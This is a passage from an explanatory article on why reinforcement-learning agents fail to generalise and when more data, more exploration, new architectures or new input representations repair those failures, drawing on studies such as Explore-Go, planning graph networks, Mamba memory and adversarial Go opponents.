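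By the definitions used here, both are shift failures, because the agents have no regret in training. More training pictures would reduce mistakes. But the guessing agent could also do better without labelling pictures more accurately, by changing its guess after an error. It had no chance to learn this in training, because it never made an error there. A different algorithm, such as Ghosh and colleagues' LEEP, can help. LEEP trains an ensemble of policies to approximate the epistemic POMDP, and it generalised better than PPO on four Procgen games.

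### Equal scores, different policies

Usually, nobody knows all the rules a network might have learned. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, avoided this problem by building a known set of policies into a small language model. Each prompt was a multiple-choice question labelled A or B, and the same questions appeared under both labels. The researchers first trained the model to imitate "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob", who does the reverse. After this stage, the model acted as each character about half the time.

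The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model began answering as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer the B questions, since they were identical to the A questions apart from the label. Training on B instead had the opposite effect.

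A larger version had six labels and 20 policies, each of which answered questions with three of the labels and refused the rest. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one policy that answered all three, and accuracy on the other labels fell to zero. Training on A alone would have left ten policies tied for the best score, and training on A and D would have left four. A high score on one label is therefore weak evidence of how the model will treat the others.

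Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed an idealised mixture in which training changes only the weight $w_i$ of each policy, starting from fixed policies with expected rewards $r_i$. Policies with less than the highest reward eventually disappear. If policies $i$ and $j$ tie for the highest reward $r^*$, and $\bar{R}$ is the mixture's current average reward, then under gradient ascent on the usual softmax parameters

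$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar{R})$$

The right-hand side is positive when policy $i$ starts with more weight, so its lead grows even though both policies score equally well.

Another of their experiments fits this prediction. Each question had a year instead of a letter, and each policy answered questions up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. The policies with cutoffs of 2025 and 2026 both answer questions from 2025, so they score equally in training on that year. The initial training examples favoured the 2025 cutoff by three to one. After reinforcement learning on 2025 questions, the model followed the 2025 cutoff 81% of the time, a lead of at least four to one over the 2026 cutoff. Further training on 2026 questions shifted the model to the 2026 cutoff, but it still refused every question from 2027.

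The experiments show that a rising score can come from choosing between existing policies, and that the chosen policy may be worse on other tasks. They can't show how often such mixtures arise in ordinary training, because the researchers installed these policies deliberately and gave them obvious labels.

There is also evidence that the choice between tied rules is partly predictable in networks without this preparation. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with one goal object and others with two in succession. They then placed every possible pair of 24 objects, including some with colours and shapes the agents had never seen, in new mazes and recorded which object each agent reached first.

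The training reward did not determine these choices, but they were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object $x$ over object $y$ as

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_x - s_y)}}$$

If three objects had scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent would choose the first over the second 73% of the time and over the third 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

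Agents trained on one goal and then another often kept a preference for features of the first goal, even when the second goal did not share them. Two agents with the same score on their latest task can therefore behave differently elsewhere because of what they learned earlier.

Brown and Young also found that shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had seen the opposite in a maze. Their agents, trained to reach a yellow line, had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and went to the gem 89% of the time. Engineers may therefore have to test a network on the objects in question to predict which feature it will rely on.

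## When does broader training data repair the failure?

More training data can repair a shift failure by covering states that the old data lacked, or by making a wrong rule lose reward during training. More data is much less likely to help if the network can't learn the old and new tasks together, so it is worth doing a small joint-training run before collecting a large dataset.

"More data" can mean several things. The table shows what each kind of data would add in the five-by-five maze for an agent that has walked only the eight-move route.

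| What the engineer adds | Example in the small maze | Effect on the training support |
|---|---|---|
| Samples of the same task | More walks along the same route | Almost none |
| Exploration | The agent also wanders into the left-hand corridor | Adds reachable states |
| Start states | Some episodes begin at the dead end, or in the sealed cell | Adds reachable states, and unreachable ones if the simulator can place the agent there |
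| Tasks | Mazes with other walls or another goal | Adds states that no action in the old maze could produce |

More samples can widen the support of the training data a little, because rare states eventually appear. A state that occurs in one episode in a million will almost certainly appear in ten million episodes, but only about ten times. If the engineer started one episode in a hundred in that state, the same ten million episodes would contain 100,000 visits.

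Additional training tasks can help even if they don't include the test tasks. In the earlier example of a generator with 64,800 combinations of doorways and goals, even 10,000 training levels would cover at most about 15% of the combinations. After training on 64,000 mazes, Cobbe and colleagues' agents performed almost as well on new mazes as on their training mazes, although the larger test mazes were almost certainly not in the training set.

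### More tasks or more recordings?

Hidaoui and colleagues compared these options for teams of agents that learn from recorded data. They used four environments:

- In Level-Based Foraging, agents have to gather around a piece of food, and can collect it only if their combined level is high enough.
- In Connector, each agent draws a path to its own target, and the paths block the other agents.
- In RWARE, warehouse robots fetch shelves and deliver them, and a collision ends the episode.
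- In SMAX, a simplified version of the game StarCraft, a team of marines fights a computer-controlled team.

The researchers built 28 training sets by training an online agent on each task and recording its play at regular intervals, so most sets mix unskilled and skilled play. They tested on 34 other tasks, many with larger teams than any in training. The last column of the table shows how many times higher the test score was after training on several tasks than after training on one. It uses the largest gain they found and averages over three learning algorithms.

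| Environment | Training tasks | Test tasks | Team size in training | Team size in tests | Gain on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 5 | 4 | 2–5 | 3–8 | 1.3× |
| Connector | 10 | 11 | 3–13 | 18–45 | 2.9× |
| RWARE | 8 | 12 | 2–8 | 16–32 | 5.4× |
| SMAX | 5 | 7 | 3–10 | 4–13 | 3.2× |

Robots in RWARE cannot add other robots to their warehouse, so the test tasks are all unreachable from the training tasks. But each robot sees only a three-by-three patch around itself, and many patches in a warehouse with 32 robots probably look like patches in a crowded warehouse with eight. This may partly explain why the agents coped with such large teams. In SMAX, a battle between teams of six can shrink to four against four, so some of the smaller test battles resemble the later stages of training battles.

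A large relative improvement can also come from a low starting score. The RWARE agents trained on all eight tasks scored only 0.42 to 0.62 on the test tasks, depending on the algorithm. On this scale, 1 is the best score of an online agent trained on the test task itself. The online agent is a rough retraining control because it uses the same kind of network. Broader data therefore repaired much of the failure in RWARE, but far from all of it.

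Hidaoui and colleagues made three versions of the RWARE datasets to find out whether extra recordings would have done just as well. The smallest version held about 48 million transitions across all eight tasks, and the largest about 246 million. Test scores levelled off as the data grew. All the recordings of a task came from one agent's training run, so the extra ones mostly showed more of the same behaviour in the same warehouse.

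Better recordings did not help much either. Using only play from the last third of each online run raised training scores but barely changed test scores. Using only the first two-thirds gave the worst training and test scores.

### When adding tasks lowers the training score

Hidaoui and colleagues found that adding tasks in RWARE lowered the training scores but raised the test scores. An engineer who watched only the training score would have concluded that the broader data made the agent worse. In the bound on test regret, the training error grew while the distance to the nearest training task shrank.

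Limited network capacity and less practice on each task could both explain the fall. Capacity did matter, since larger networks raised both scores, with consistent gains up to 6.2 million parameters. In the three easier environments, scores levelled off at smaller sizes. But an earlier study of one of these algorithms on single tasks found that the narrowest network worked best, so a larger network may be worth using only when the training data is broad enough.

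Test performance also depends on how each training batch mixes the tasks. When the researchers drew each batch from one randomly chosen task, instead of dividing it equally among the tasks, test scores in RWARE fell by an average of 37% for the two algorithms they tried. The agents had the same tasks and recordings in both cases, so if new tasks bring no benefit, it is worth checking how the batches are drawn before giving up on the data.

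Training on more tasks doesn't always help. One of the three algorithms, CQL-Sable, did worse in Level-Based Foraging as the number of tasks grew. Hidaoui and colleagues attribute this to the lack of poor play in those recordings. They also cite a 2021 study by Yu and colleagues, which found that adding data from other tasks can lower an offline agent's performance, particularly when the tasks are very different.

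### Offline reinforcement learning against behaviour cloning

In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) studied whether the choice of algorithm matters for single agents when the data is broad. Hidaoui and colleagues report that offline reinforcement learning generalised poorly to new tasks in this study and usually did worse than simple behaviour cloning. Mediratta and colleagues also found that extra transitions helped much less than extra tasks, as in RWARE.

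Hidaoui and colleagues report a different result for behaviour cloning. The table gives their mean scores on the test tasks, with standard errors, after training on all the tasks in each environment. BC-Sable is behaviour cloning, and the other two are offline reinforcement learning methods.

| Environment | Oryx | CQL-Sable | BC-Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWARE | 0.587 ± 0.054 | 0.620 ± 0.066 | 0.415 ± 0.050 |
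| Level-Based Foraging | 0.803 ± 0.026 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.797 ± 0.030 |
| Connector | 0.852 ± 0.002 | 0.668 ± 0.018 | 0.775 ± 0.004 |
| SMAX | 0.73 ± 0.012 | 0.89 ± 0.027 | 0.88 ± 0.01 |
| Combined | 0.752 ± 0.023 | 0.697 ± 0.024 | 0.718 ± 0.027 |

Cloning never has the highest score, but the paper's conclusion that offline methods consistently beat it is too strong. In Level-Based Foraging and SMAX, the lead over cloning is smaller than the standard errors. The highest-scoring method also varies by environment, and an engineer has to choose one before seeing the test scores. Overall, Oryx leads cloning by 0.034, about one standard error of the difference, and CQL-Sable scores lower than cloning.

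The researchers think the two studies disagree because their training data differed. They say Mediratta and colleagues used only expert play, which suits cloning, while offline reinforcement learning benefits from data that also includes mistakes. The RWARE scores fit this explanation, because those datasets are the most varied in quality and cloning did clearly worse there. The Connector scores fit it less well, because Oryx beat cloning by a clear margin even though most of that data is also expert play.

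In three of the four environments, going from one training task to several affected scores more than the choice of algorithm did. In RWARE, adding tasks raised scores by a factor of 5.4, while the best algorithm scored about 1.5 times as much as the worst. The exception was Level-Based Foraging, where adding tasks raised scores by a factor of 1.3 and the best algorithm scored 1.4 times as much as the worst.

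### More exploration from the same 40 starts

An online agent can also broaden its data without new tasks by exploring more. In a 2023 study on the Four Rooms grid, Weltevrede and colleagues trained DQN agents from 40 start states and varied only how much the agents explored. Each agent began by acting entirely at random, and its probability of taking a random action fell gradually to 1% over the first 50,000, 100,000, 200,000, 300,000 or 500,000 steps of a 500,000-step run. The shortest schedule makes about 6% of all steps random and the longest about half. The replay buffer kept every step, so the early exploration remained available throughout training.

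The amount of exploration had little effect on training scores, but agents that explored more acted optimally in a larger share of the reachable states. They also scored higher on 40 new start states that they could have reached in training, as expected given that they had practised in more of the reachable states. They scored higher even on 40 unreachable starts, where the doorways were in positions that never occurred in training. With 100 runs for each schedule, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

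The balance of the data mattered as well as its range. In longer runs of a million steps, the test scores of agents with an ordinary replay buffer began to fall after exploration stopped, because routine play made up more and more of the buffer. The researchers then sampled every recorded state-action pair equally often. Agents trained this way learned a little more slowly and had slightly lower training scores, but their test scores kept improving. Reweighting can therefore keep rare states from having too little influence on a network's training.

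Weltevrede and colleagues also tested which part of the network held the benefit. They froze the convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer, then trained a new final layer on a narrow set of near-optimal play. The agent quickly recovered its training score, and it did better on the tests if the frozen layers came from an agent that had explored more. Freezing only the convolutional layers did not have this effect. Witty and colleagues froze only those layers, which may help explain why random starts in Amidar improved play but didn't reliably produce more reusable layers.

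### Why states that the test never visits can help

It is less obvious why practice in old layouts should help in new ones. Weltevrede and colleagues explain this with a cross-shaped grid. The agent starts at the tip of one of the four arms and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training levels has a different starting arm and background colour. The agent can also step directly from the tip of one arm to the tip of a neighbouring arm.

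An agent that always takes the shortest path sees each colour in only one arm. In the blue level it might always move down, and in the red level always left. It can then get a perfect training score by choosing its direction from the background colour and ignoring its position. This rule is useless on a white background, which never appears in training.

If the agent explores, it visits all four arms against each background, so its data covers all 16 combinations of arm and colour instead of four. In this data, the right move on a blue background depends on the arm. A policy that uses only the colour will therefore lose reward, while one that uses the agent's position will do well in every combination. The position-based policy should also work on a white background, even though the data still contains no white states.

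Exploration broadens the training data in a similar way to moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels, except that the agent finds the informative states itself. Weltevrede and colleagues compare it to data augmentation, in which engineers train a network on altered copies of its data, such as recoloured images, to teach it what to ignore. The engineers must know in advance which alterations leave the right answer unchanged. An exploring agent can learn this from the environment, but only for features that vary within the states it can reach.

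### Explore first, then train

Weltevrede and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Explore-Go. It changes how each training episode begins:

1. Draw a whole number $k$ at random between 0 and a maximum $K$.
2. Explore for $k$ steps, ignoring the environment's reward. The agent can act at random or follow a separate policy that seeks out unfamiliar states.
3. Treat the state it has reached as the start of the episode, and clear any memory of how it got there.
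4. Continue with the ordinary learning algorithm, and train the main policy only on these later steps.

Explore-Go changes only where a training episode starts, so it also works with algorithms such as PPO that need fresh data from the current policy. The agent does not explore first in tests. In the coloured grid, ordinary PPO learned the training levels almost perfectly but did not consistently reach the centre on a white background. PPO with Explore-Go learned more slowly and ended with a similar training score, but did much better on the white background.

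The exploratory steps are discarded because they often lead to poor value estimates. Suppose the maze agent explores as far as the dead end and the episode stops there. Its data includes the dead end but no journey from there to the goal, so the network has to estimate the dead end's value from other uncertain estimates. If the agent instead starts a proper attempt from the dead end, it can eventually learn to walk to the goal and find the correct value, 0.31.

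Several comparisons in Four Rooms support this account. When Weltevrede and colleagues added a small share of random steps to a DQN agent's replay buffer, its test score rose slightly, but so did the average error in its value estimates. Another version that explored throughout training visited more of the reachable states and actions than Explore-Go, but had larger value errors and generalised worse. Adding Explore-Go's own exploratory steps to the buffer also increased the errors and lowered the test score.

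However, these methods also differ in how often the agent trains on each state, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not fully separated the effects of coverage and accuracy. A cleaner test would train two agents on the same exploratory states, one with its own estimates as targets and the other with the correct values. This is possible in Four Rooms, which is small enough to calculate the correct value of every reachable state.

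### Where Explore-Go helped and where it didn't

The table summarises the results on unseen levels. ViZDoom is a first-person game in which the agent searches a maze for a green vest. The vest had four possible locations in training and 14 in the test. Finger Turn and Reacher are simulated robot tasks.

| Environment | Base algorithm | Effect of Explore-Go on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms, 200 training levels | DQN and PPO | Better |
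| ViZDoom maze | A version of PPO with memory | Better |
| Finger Turn, from images | SAC with randomly cropped images | Better |
| Reacher, from images | SAC with randomly cropped images | No clear benefit |
| Finger Turn and Reacher, from exact state information | SAC | Slightly better, possibly by chance |
| Procgen, 16 games | PPO | Possibly better in 3, possibly slightly worse in 2, no significant difference in 11 |

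In most of the successful cases, the agent has to reach a particular place or position. Results are much weaker on Procgen, which is a more varied test. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploration policy was too poor to find interesting new starting states. The three games where Explore-Go may have helped all contain objects that move by themselves, so the scene changes even if the agent barely moves. If the starting states in the other games were hardly more varied than before, the experiment is weak evidence about whether varied starts would help. Measuring how much the starting states differed would show whether this was the case.

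Explore-Go also has a drawback, because the main policy learns nothing from the exploratory steps at the start of an episode. These steps averaged 25 per episode in Four Rooms, where $K = 50$, and 100 in Procgen, where $K = 200$. The comparisons count them, so Explore-Go made its gains with less training data for the main policy. But in Four Rooms, PPO with Explore-Go ended with a lower training score than ordinary PPO, and in some Procgen games the main effect was slower learning. Explore-Go is a poor choice for an agent that will only ever meet its training levels from their usual starts.

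Other evidence from Procgen also favours exploration. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that exploring helps an agent learn things that are useful in unseen environments, as well as helping it solve the training ones. Their method, EDE, keeps several estimates of each action's value and steers the agent towards states where its limited experience leaves it uncertain. They report that EDE was the first method based on learning action values to match or beat the best results on both Procgen and Crafter, another benchmark for generalisation.

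In Four Rooms, the version that explored throughout training used one component of EDE, which gives each of many parallel copies of the agent a different tendency to explore. It left out EDE's multiple value estimates, so Explore-Go's advantage there doesn't show that it would beat the full EDE method of Jiang and colleagues. EDE also works only with off-policy algorithms, so an engineer who uses PPO can't simply add it.

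### Variation that the simulator lacks

An agent can't reach a state that its simulator never produces, however much it explores. If a Four Rooms test puts doorways in new positions and exploring the training layouts doesn't improve test performance, the engineer has to generate new layouts for training.

Robotics engineers often broaden the training data through domain randomisation, varying simulator settings such as colours or friction between episodes. Weltevrede and colleagues contrast this with Explore-Go because domain randomisation deliberately creates new and often unreachable conditions. They also note that a single simulator setting can rarely reproduce the real world, so a robot trained in simulation usually has to generalise outside its training distribution.

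Suppose a simulator varies the floor's friction but carries out every motor command instantly, while the real robot responds with a 50-millisecond delay. An engineer could train on a million friction values, explore from every start state and still have no data that includes a delay. The policy might also score well on held-out friction values and so look ready for the real robot.

In this case, adding a delay to the simulator would be much more useful than adding another million levels. If nobody knows what the simulator lacks, it can help to replay the real robot's recorded commands in the simulator and see where the movements diverge. If the delay differs between robots, training on many delays may not be enough. A policy that receives only the current position can't infer the delay, so it may also need a memory of its recent commands and their effects.

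## When does a different architecture repair the failure?

A different architecture can repair a failure when the old one can't represent a good policy, can't learn one from a practical amount of data, or tends to pick up a rule that works only in training. If the agent just lacks practice in the states where it fails, a new architecture will probably fail there too.

An architecture can have one of these properties without the others. A lookup table can represent a perfect policy for any number of mazes, but it has to learn each maze from scratch. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so what it learns about a corner in one maze carries over to corners in others. Two networks that learn equally well to reach a yellow line may still differ in whether they go to a yellow gem or a red line when both are present.

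High scores in training and in the retraining control show that the architecture can represent good policies for those tasks, but not which rule it will learn when several fit the training data. Network size alone doesn't reliably predict generalisation either, since larger networks helped the warehouse robots while some smaller ones did better in the changed versions of Amidar.

### Facts that a network can't connect

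Classical planning is a good place to study what networks can represent, because each problem is a list of facts and logicians have worked out which properties of such lists certain networks can compute. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) trained policies on small problems in ten planning domains and tested them on larger ones.

They used a graph neural network, which keeps a vector of numbers for each object and updates the vectors in rounds. In each round, objects that appear in the same fact exchange messages. For example, if truck 1 is at the depot, their vectors influence each other. The same network can process any number of objects.

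Policies trained with one version of the algorithm solved every test problem in six domains. The table shows their results in the other four. The last two columns give the average number of steps to the goal on validation problems, which were closer in size to the training problems.

| Domain | Test problems solved | Steps on validation problems, best policy | Steps on validation problems, learned policy |
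|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (keys and locked doors) | 79% | 18.1 | 84.2 |
| Logistics (trucks and planes) | 36% | 9.0 | 511.8 |
| Reward (collecting items in a maze) | 80% | 22.2 | 167.3 |
| Spanner (collecting tools in a corridor) | 68% | 130.7 | 130.8 |

In Spanner, the policy was almost perfect on the validation problems but failed on larger ones, which looks like a shift failure. In the other three domains, it already did badly on the validation problems, so a learning failure is more likely.

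The network fails in Logistics because it can't always tell whether a package is already in the right city. A good policy has to know this, since trucks carry packages within a city and planes carry them between cities. Suppose two cities each have a depot and an airport, with one truck at each depot carrying one package. In one problem, each package has to go to the airport in its own city, and in another, each has to go to the airport in the other city. In both problems, every package is in a truck at a depot, every depot shares a city with an airport, and every airport is the destination of one package. If everything else is symmetrical too, the objects exchange the same messages in both problems, so the network must give both the same value, even though the second takes more steps because the packages have to fly.

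Neither more training nor wider layers can remove this limit, because networks of this kind can compute only what can be expressed in a logic with two variables and counting, and this check needs three variables. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021) had found the same pattern with optimal policies in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*. Their networks learned general policies in domains where two-variable features were enough, but not in domains that needed three-variable ones.

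### Add the missing fact or change the network?

One repair is to compute the missing relation in advance and add it to the input. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, reported that such derived facts let graph networks solve domains they otherwise could not. In the policy-gradient study, the share of Logistics problems solved rose from 36% to 91% when the researchers added a fact for each package that was in its destination city and kept the same network architecture.

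The plans were still about 4.5 times as long as the best ones. Finding the shortest plan in Logistics is NP-hard, so a compact policy that is optimal for problems of every size probably doesn't exist, but a policy that delivers every package can be simple. Ordinary training pushes the network towards the shortest plans, so the researchers changed the objective to the probability of reaching the goal without entering a cycle. With both changes, the policy solved every test problem, and its plans were only 11% longer than the best ones.

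The success rate alone would have been misleading here. Another version of the algorithm solved 77% of the Logistics problems without any repair, but its plans were 77 times as long as the best ones. The evaluation stopped the policy from returning to states it had already visited, so even a poor policy could eventually reach the goal by chance.

Adding a fact by hand works only if the engineer knows which one is missing. The alternative is an architecture that can combine relations itself. A network that keeps a vector for every triple of objects can do this, but with 100 objects it needs a million vectors. The network in *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2024) instead keeps a vector for every pair, or 10,000 for 100 objects. Added artificial facts connect the pairs (A, B) and (B, C) to the pair (A, C), so that the network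 can learn that a truck at a depot in a city is in that city. The version that needs the least computation adds these connections only when A and B appear together in some fact and so do B and C.

This version, which needs the least computation, clearly outperformed the original network and a rival design that approximates triples more closely but needs more computation. It keeps the original network's update rule and changes only the input, so it is hard to separate the input from the architecture. Ståhlberg and colleagues give another example in which an agent has to reach a cell in a grid with obstacles. The original network can represent a general policy if each cell is one object, but not if the facts describe each cell of the same grid by separate row and column objects.

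### How far messages travel

The number of rounds also limits a graph network. After $L$ rounds, a cell's vector can depend only on cells up to $L$ steps away, so it is the same whether the nearest reward is $L+1$ steps away or 500. The vector therefore can't encode the length of any shortest path longer than $L$. The final output combines the vectors of all the cells, so in principle the vector of a cell halfway along a path could depend on both ends, but this only raises the limit to about $2L$.

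Ståhlberg and colleagues used 30 rounds. Their Reward grids were at most 10 cells wide in training and 15 to 25 cells wide in the test. Without obstacles, the two farthest cells are 18 steps apart in a 10-by-10 grid and 48 steps apart in a 25-by-25 grid. Thirty rounds cover the first distance but not the second, so a network can represent an excellent policy for every training grid but not for the test grids. A new agent trained on the large grids with the same 30 rounds would have the same limit, even though the test score would look like a shift failure.

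The researchers blame this limit for the failures in Reward, where the agent couldn't move towards rewards that were too far away. The limit may not fully explain them, because the validation grids were only 10 cells wide and the learned policy already took far too many steps there. Obstacles can make paths longer, so it would help to check how many of the failures involved a path of more than 30 steps. More rounds are the obvious repair, but the paper reports no repaired score for Reward. It reports none for Grid either, because the problem generator produced too many trivial or impossible problems.

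Spanner needed a different repair. The agent walks along a corridor, collecting spanners to tighten nuts at the far end. If it arrives with too few, it can never finish. The network can represent the difference between these dead ends and other states, so limited expressivity doesn't explain the failure. When the researchers replaced the learned value function with a table of exact values during training, the policy solved every test problem.

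They concluded that the original algorithm had not sampled dead ends often enough. Each step costs 1 and the discount factor is 0.999, so the correct cost of a dead end is $1/(1-0.999)$, or 1,000. If the estimate starts at zero and each update adds one step's cost, it takes about 693 updates to reach half that value. The abstract claims that the failures have little to do with reinforcement learning algorithms, but this failure apparently did involve the algorithm. The table of values isn't a general solution because it works only on small problems.

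### A memory that training never produced

Sometimes the architecture looks guilty and isn't. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and compresses everything so far into a memory of fixed size. In the models that Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied, the memory $h_t$ and the output $y_t$ follow

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$$

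where $x_t$ is the current input. Nothing in these equations limits the length of the sequence. But language models of this kind often get much worse beyond the length they trained on, and other researchers had responded by changing how the memory works, for instance by making it forget old text.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu instead proposed the "unexplored states hypothesis". Training always starts with an empty memory and stops after, say, 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). A longer text can produce memories unlike any in training, and the model has never learned to make predictions from them. This would be a distribution-shift failure inside the network. Their experiments used supervised next-token prediction, not reinforcement learning, so they are only an analogy for agents with memory.

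Models trained on longer sequences handled long texts better, so the architecture can represent what long texts require. The researchers then trained finished Mamba-2 models of three sizes for 100 more steps, about 0.02% of their original training. They kept the sequences short and changed only the memory at the start of each one. The table shows whether the models kept working on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens.

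| Memory at the start of each training sequence | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slightly better | No | No |
| Noise with the mean and variance of real memories | Much better | Much better | No |
| Final memory from an unrelated sequence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Final memory from the previous part of the same text | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The random-noise control runs had the same number of extra steps but failed, so neither further training nor variety is enough on its own. Random noise is a bit like putting the maze agent inside a wall, a new state that it will never face, whereas the final memory of another sequence is more like starting it at the dead end.

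A model could pass this test using only recent text, so the researchers also tried tasks that depend on distant information. One model trained on copying sequences of 50 to 100 tokens, then had to copy sequences of 300. Starting the model with memories from other sequences raised its accuracy from 27% to 47%, though it still got more than half of the characters wrong.

### Go programs with both repairs

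Researchers have tried to fix a weakness in Go programs with both new data and a new architecture. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, plays far better than any human, but researchers in an earlier study trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of games. The opponent loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering the game towards unusual positions in which KataGo misjudges whether a group of stones is safe.

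KataGo's developer suggested that the convolutional network might be to blame, because it could learn to judge groups with a local method that breaks down on larger ones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals.

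Tseng and colleagues also tested two ways of broadening the training data. In the first, KataGo's developer had already started a small share of its training games, at most a few tenths of a percent, from the troublesome positions. In the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an opponent learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat the opponent. They tested each program against opponents trained specifically against it.

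| Program | Search steps per move | Opponent | Games the opponent won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | New kind of strategy | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Variant of the old strategy | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Another variant | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Newly trained | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | Same as in the row above | 4% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Last opponent from the nine rounds | 42% |
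| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Variant of the old strategy | 78% |

None of the repairs in the table solved the problem, and they can't be ranked because the opponents and the amount of search differ. The vision transformer lost 2.5% of its games even to the original opponent, which had trained only against a convolutional network. This suggests that the two architectures share a weakness. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause, although they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They also cite concurrent work in which a hybrid of the two designs was more robust on a set of these positions but still vulnerable.

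Broader data fixed the particular failures it covered. After each of the nine rounds, the program beat the opponent it had just trained against in more than 95% of games when it had enough time to search. The architecture can therefore represent a defence against any one of these opponents. But the program kept learning defences that failed against small variations, even though people find the variations no harder to handle. Training the new opponent took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program.

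Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only itself is rarely led to explore positions that both sides misjudge in the same way. This explanation is plausible, since all the programs were trained by self-play, but the argument for it is mostly by elimination. Training a strong program against a varied population of opponents, as the researchers suggest, would test it more directly.

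### New combinations of familiar objects

When tasks combine many objects, as with the eight cubes, training can't cover every combination. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that meet familiar kinds of object in new combinations.

In one experiment, an agent drives around a roundabout with four other vehicles. In training, the other vehicles are either all cars or all bicycles, and in the test they are mixed. There are 16 ways to assign a type to each vehicle, and training covers only two. The agent can't change the vehicles' types, so it can't reach the other 14 combinations however much it explores. Duan and colleagues conclude that more data can't solve the problem. This is true of data from the same training environment, but an engineer who controls the simulator could add mixed traffic.

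The agents' value estimates did not reveal the problem. CQL, an offline reinforcement learning method, assigned about the same values to mixed traffic as to familiar traffic, even in episodes that went badly.

Duan and colleagues propose a conditional diffusion model as the policy. It turns random noise into a short plan of future states and actions by removing the noise step by step. At each step, the network also receives a list of the types of object present. The agent carries out the first action of the plan and then makes a new plan. The model learned by behaviour cloning from successful drives in all-car and all-bicycle traffic. In mixed traffic, it had about half as many crashes as the other methods, which included PPO, CQL and an ordinary cloned network.

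They also tested the diffusion model in StarCraft battles with three types of unit. Units trained in teams of a single type and then fought in mixed teams. The standard method, a multi-agent version of PPO, lost 33% of its performance in three-against-three battles and 55% in five-against-five battles. Letting the diffusion model control one unit raised the success rate by 17% and 23% respectively. If all these percentages are relative, the smaller teams recovered from 67% to 78% of their original level and the larger ones from 45% to 55%. The other units still used the old policy, so a full recovery was unlikely.

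The comparison with the ordinary cloned network is the most informative, since neither method learns a value function. But the diffusion model also plans several steps ahead and receives the object types through a separate part of the network, so its advantage could have several sources. In StarCraft, models that received the types this way generally did better than diffusion models that didn't. A maze experiment is less convincing. A model without extra information failed on new start and end points, and the model that drew a valid path had been given three points along the route, which revealed much of the answer.

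Duan and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a diffusion model gives new combinations a nonzero probability. They acknowledge that their trained models may not meet these assumptions. Even a model that does can give a state some probability and still choose a bad action there. The method also has trouble with kinds of object that never appeared in training, and it is slow because it must repeat the denoising for every new plan.

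### Changing what the network receives

Changing how the input represents the world is an easier option than changing the architecture. In an earlier experiment, replacing two coordinates in a maze robot's input with smooth functions of them greatly improved the robot's score.

Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, tested this with world models, which predict what will happen after each action. They used two methods, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, and trained each in one room of a four-room grid. They then froze the models and measured their prediction errors in the other rooms. The rules were the same everywhere, so "forward" always moved the agent one cell unless something was in the way. Each model received one of three descriptions of the agent's situation:

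- With its global position and direction, the errors grew in new rooms, especially in the room where both coordinates were outside the training range.
- With its direction and its distance to the nearest obstacle on each side, the errors stayed much more stable.
- With all of this information together, the results fell in between.

The other rooms also had different layouts, so the researchers isolated the effect of position by moving the training room 26 or 39 cells sideways and changing nothing else. The room is 13 cells wide, so every horizontal coordinate was new, but each action had the same effect. The models that received global positions again did worse, while those that received distances remained much more stable. The combined description gave the middle result, even though it contains everything in the distance description. A network could ignore the global position and do just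 as well in a new room, but training in a single room doesn't penalise it for using the position.

When the layout changed, some of the errors came from missing information instead. A position doesn't show where new obstacles are, so no network, whatever its architecture, could have predicted every collision from it.

Mesbah and Wu call the distance description an optimistic reference, because they chose it to be insensitive to this kind of move. They also measured only one-step prediction errors, so the results don't show how well an agent would act. The distance description would be a poor choice for some tasks. If four rooms are identical and the goal is in one of them, the agent can't work out from the distances which room it is in. Removing the global position to improve generalisation could then replace a shift failure with a learning failure.

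## How does the distinction apply to language models trained by reinforcement learning?

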